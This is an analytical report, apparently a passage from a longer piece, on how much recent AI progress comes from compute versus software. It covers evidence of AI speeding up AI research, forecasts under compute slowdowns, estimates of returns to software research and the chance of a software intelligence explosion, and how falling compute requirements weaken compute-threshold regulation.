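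A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that its rapid growth may have had a one-time effect, moving capabilities less than a year ahead of the old trend. If AI systems are speeding up research, though, progress should stay fast after reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, and may keep accelerating as the systems improve. Fable 5.2's score is weak evidence either way because it was at the top of the expected range. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models predicted a score of about 168 for its release date, with a 90 percent range up to about 174.

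It is hard to infer from OpenAI's internal data whether heavier use of AI has sped up research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used about 900 percent more tokens than in July and changed about eight times as much code per person, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. If research depends mainly on the number of experiments, and the supply of chips limits that number, more code may bring little extra progress. But AI could help researchers choose better experiments without running more of them.

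Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks. He calculates that benchmark scores imply models can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those they manage in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they manage at Google.

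The question matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, and that AI must plausibly be the cause rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but outsiders lack the records needed to judge the second condition.

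A company could test more directly how much AI contributes to its research gains by giving randomly chosen research teams less access to AI, keeping their compute for experiments the same, and comparing the compute-equivalent gains that teams find with and without the restriction. To measure the effect of reasoning training, it could apply its old and new reinforcement-learning methods to the same base model, with several amounts of training compute and a fixed limit on tokens per answer. If it also released the pretraining compute behind each published loss, readers could see how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs.

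### What developers credit

Developers have this information but rarely include it in their public explanations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2025 that he would guess algorithmic progress is "maybe ~4x/year", which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months. His figure is close to many outside estimates, but he gave no data or range with it, so it is better treated as an informed opinion than as an independent measurement.

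Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI hadn't significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. Outsiders can't check this explanation without knowing how much compute Argon and its predecessor used. "Organizational investment" is also hard to treat as a separate contribution, because hiring more researchers or coordinating them better improves a model only through its data, algorithms or use of compute.

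A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in November. His emphasis differs from that of the earlier statement, but the two may refer to different models. Both could also be true of the same models, since progress could stay steady if AI helped more while other improvements became harder to find. Without an estimate of how fast the lab would have progressed without that help, it is unclear how large a contribution "major" describes.

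Anthropic's most specific disclosure is about compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That is below the entire range estimated above for GPT-4.5. If Claude Fable 5 was one of those models, it scored 25 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI with less training compute.

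McCandlish gave an upper limit rather than figures for each model. It isn't clear whether the limit covers generating attempts during reinforcement learning, producing synthetic text or training any teacher models, which are the parts of the total most likely to have grown since GPT-4.5.

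## What the split changes in forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster who extends the trend in AI capabilities without knowing what drove it assumes that every driver will keep growing as before. Compute may not, because each larger training run needs more money, chips and power. The effect of a slowdown would depend on how much of past progress came from compute, and on whether software can keep improving without more of it.

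### Effective compute as an input

Many forecasts start from effective compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and converted expected algorithmic progress into additional compute. Its median date for human-level AI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated software progress.

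*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a similar approach. It multiplies actual compute by software efficiency, S, to get effective compute, which determines what share of work tasks AI can do. Software efficiency improves according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on software research and θ is how productive that spending is. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes as spending rises, and a positive φ means that improvements get harder to find. A software improvement makes all of a developer's chips more useful, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases.

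The model leaves out the availability and quality of data, and it doesn't allow software gains to vary with the scale of training. Its developers acknowledge both limitations. The second matters a great deal if growth in compute slows.

Suppose compute grows 4× a year and software improves 3× a year, so that effective compute grows 12× a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to rise 1,000-fold if compute growth fell to 2× a year or stopped. The times depend on what share of software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, relies on growing compute.

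| Growth in compute | Software doesn't rely on compute growth | Half of software progress does | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 12× a year (2.8 years) | 12× (2.8 years) | 12× (2.8 years) |
| 2× a year | 6× (3.9 years) | 4.6× (4.6 years) | 3.5× (5.6 years) |
| None | 3× (6.3 years) | 1.7× (12.6 years) | 1× (never) |

The top row is the same in every column, so years of steady compute growth reveal little about which column is right.

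The middle column is close to what an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies. Forethought used that version to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which won't happen again.

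### How much a compute slowdown would delay

The right-hand column corresponds to the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50 percent probability. Their model makes three main assumptions:

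- The time horizon depends on effective training compute.
- Compute for experiments is what limits algorithmic research, and the number of researchers isn't.
- Developers keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions.

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, that implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too.

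To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well. At that slope, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. Subtracting the effect of compute from the overall trend leaves software progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2× to 37×. Two families are not much evidence, though, and other models of progress would predict the same straight line.

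The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the required success rate is 80 percent, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. The one-week horizon at 50 percent success is delayed by two years, or by seven if additional compute brings diminishing returns, as the data from the two families weakly suggest.

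The calendar dates are already outdated. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of about seven months, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR figures showing that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, and reaching one month from there requires about eight doublings. These would take 4.8 years at the older rate METR used and 2.9 years at the newer one.

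The assumption about experiments matters most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, expected developers to partly offset a compute slowdown by investing more in algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to their model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this result still assumes that compute and researchers can't easily replace each other.

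Past research didn't always need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the experiments in the original papers. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and they don't show how much each innovation helped. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5× a year, so compute may limit research more in the future than it has in the past.

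### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze this possibility using a parameter called the returns to software research, r. Researchers commonly estimate it as

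r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

The threshold for an explosion is 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast in total. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

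- With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first takes six months, the next ones take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes six months.
- With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long, so the next ones take 12, 24 and 48 months.

Physical limits would eventually end any explosion, but the formula doesn't show when.

The value of r is calculated from the estimate of software progress. The number of research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4× a year since late 2022, according to one of the estimates Tadepalli uses. If software improved 3× a year over the same period, r is log 3 / log 2.4, or about 1.25. If only half of that progress would have happened without growth in compute, r is about 0.63, and each doubling would take about 50 percent longer than the last instead of 13 percent less time. The growth in research input is also uncertain.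 Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6× a year for OpenAI's staff, which would raise the first estimate of r from 1.25 to 2.3.

Tadepalli collected published central estimates ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run models has fallen, because this determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

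In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks delay the rest of the research, however efficient the AI researchers become. Efficiency is usually the tighter constraint. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

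The split also affects estimates of how large a software intelligence explosion would be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that compute and software each produced half of recent progress. If compute stayed fixed, AI systems would therefore have to produce two years' worth of software improvements to match one ordinary year of overall progress.

### Does scale dependence prevent an explosion?

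Ho argues that the usual estimates of r contain two errors with opposite effects. Many of them assume that software progress is 3× a year, while his best guess is about 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He thinks correcting this would raise r several-fold, but under the formula above r would only about double.

These estimates also err by crediting researchers with gains that came from using old innovations with more training compute. Such gains would stop during an explosion on fixed hardware. Automated researchers might instead find methods that help a lot at current scale, but Ho suspects this is hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. He now considers an explosion less likely than he used to, though still possible. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15 percent.

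Davidson replied in November 2026 that scale dependence lowers r, but probably not by much. The error is large if a company discovers a method, increases its training compute 1,000-fold and then credits the method with its benefit at the new scale, but small if the company measures progress every few months. With staff growing 2.4× a year, Davidson's two figures for a year's progress (3.3× and 2.5×) give r values of about 1.4 and 1.05. With quarterly measurements, the difference shrinks to less than 0.1.

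This is a good answer for internal company figures if companies do measure progress that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do. It is less convincing for the published estimates that Ho criticizes, because many of those come from outsiders who compared models released years apart. Their r could still need a large correction. Two months earlier, Davidson had suggested in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

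Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms add that past progress may overstate or understate future progress. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so there might be far more left to discover in an intelligence explosion that began when developers were using 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a separate objection, that finding better methods may itself require experiments with more and more compute. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out limits on both experiments and training runs.

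### Can gains from data continue?

Ho thinks improved data is a better explanation for recent progress than scale dependence, because capabilities have kept improving without much growth in training compute. If so, AI systems might be able to keep improving on fixed hardware by building better training tasks. But much of today's best data comes from people, and AI systems that surpass human experts would have to produce better data themselves.

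Davidson calls this the human-quality ceiling. Filtering removes text far below it, and paying experts for worked solutions produces data close to it. To get data above it, AI systems would have to spend time and compute constructing better examples than any that exist. Today's models also learned current methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and there would be none for methods that AI had just invented.

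He expects both problems to slow an explosion without preventing it. Progress still accelerates if every step takes 50 percent longer, as long as each step is shorter than the one before. He treats the delay as a constant percentage, so r doesn't change. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because data could become harder to improve the further it gets above the ceiling, and r would then fall.

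Some evidence supports his view. Reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data in some areas, and software progress may not have slowed even where training data is approaching the ceiling. However, the usual calculation of r counts researchers but not the experts who write training data. If spending on those experts has grown faster than the number of researchers, past gains took more human input than the calculation includes, and the estimate of r is too high.

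### Rules based on training compute

Software progress also weakens rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, models with that capability eventually fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for this decline. The 60× figure is Scher's weighted average, and his median was 16×.

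The table shows how long a capability would take to fall below a threshold at each rate:

| Compute needed today | At 3× a year | At 16× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 times the threshold | 4.2 years | 20 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times the threshold | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 20 months |

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore fall below the EU threshold in seven months to about two years. To keep covering it, regulators would have to lower the threshold as fast as the compute requirement falls.

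The 60× rate can't plausibly continue for long. After three years, a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take less than 5 × 10¹⁹, about as much as Barnett estimates for all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Some of the fast catching up also comes from training on the outputs of stronger models. A rule that only adds duties above the threshold still lets developers build those stronger models, but a ban on larger training runs would prevent new ones.

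Barnett considers such a ban, with large groups of AI chips confined to monitored data centers. As compute requirements fell, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and the system would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Limits on compute might not slow the research that lowers these requirements, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed little compute. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months.

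The times in the table are based on software saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. But a developer who wants to stay below a threshold has to match an older, larger model with less compute, and scale-dependent methods help less at smaller scales. In Davidson's example, this saving was 2.1×, compared with 3.3× when the old method had to match the new model. A hundredfold reduction would take just under four years at 3.3× a year, and more than six at 2.1×. The correction applies mainly to the 3× estimate, which comes from a formula with the same gain at every scale. The 16× and 60× figures already describe models that matched others with less compute.

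Forethought concludes that a cap on training compute could work for longer than people have assumed. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, partly because its drafters expected compute requirements to fall 3× a year. If much of that decline depends on larger training runs, the case for restricting research is weaker. The 13-month doubling time at 10¹⁸ FLOP doesn't show whether it does, because the proposed cap is a million times higher and many scale-dependent methods already work well at that level.

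Letting training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic research looks less promising if algorithmic gains depend strongly on scale, because larger runs make such gains easier to notice. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers could hardly avoid discovering the transformer. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, which proposes raising the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.
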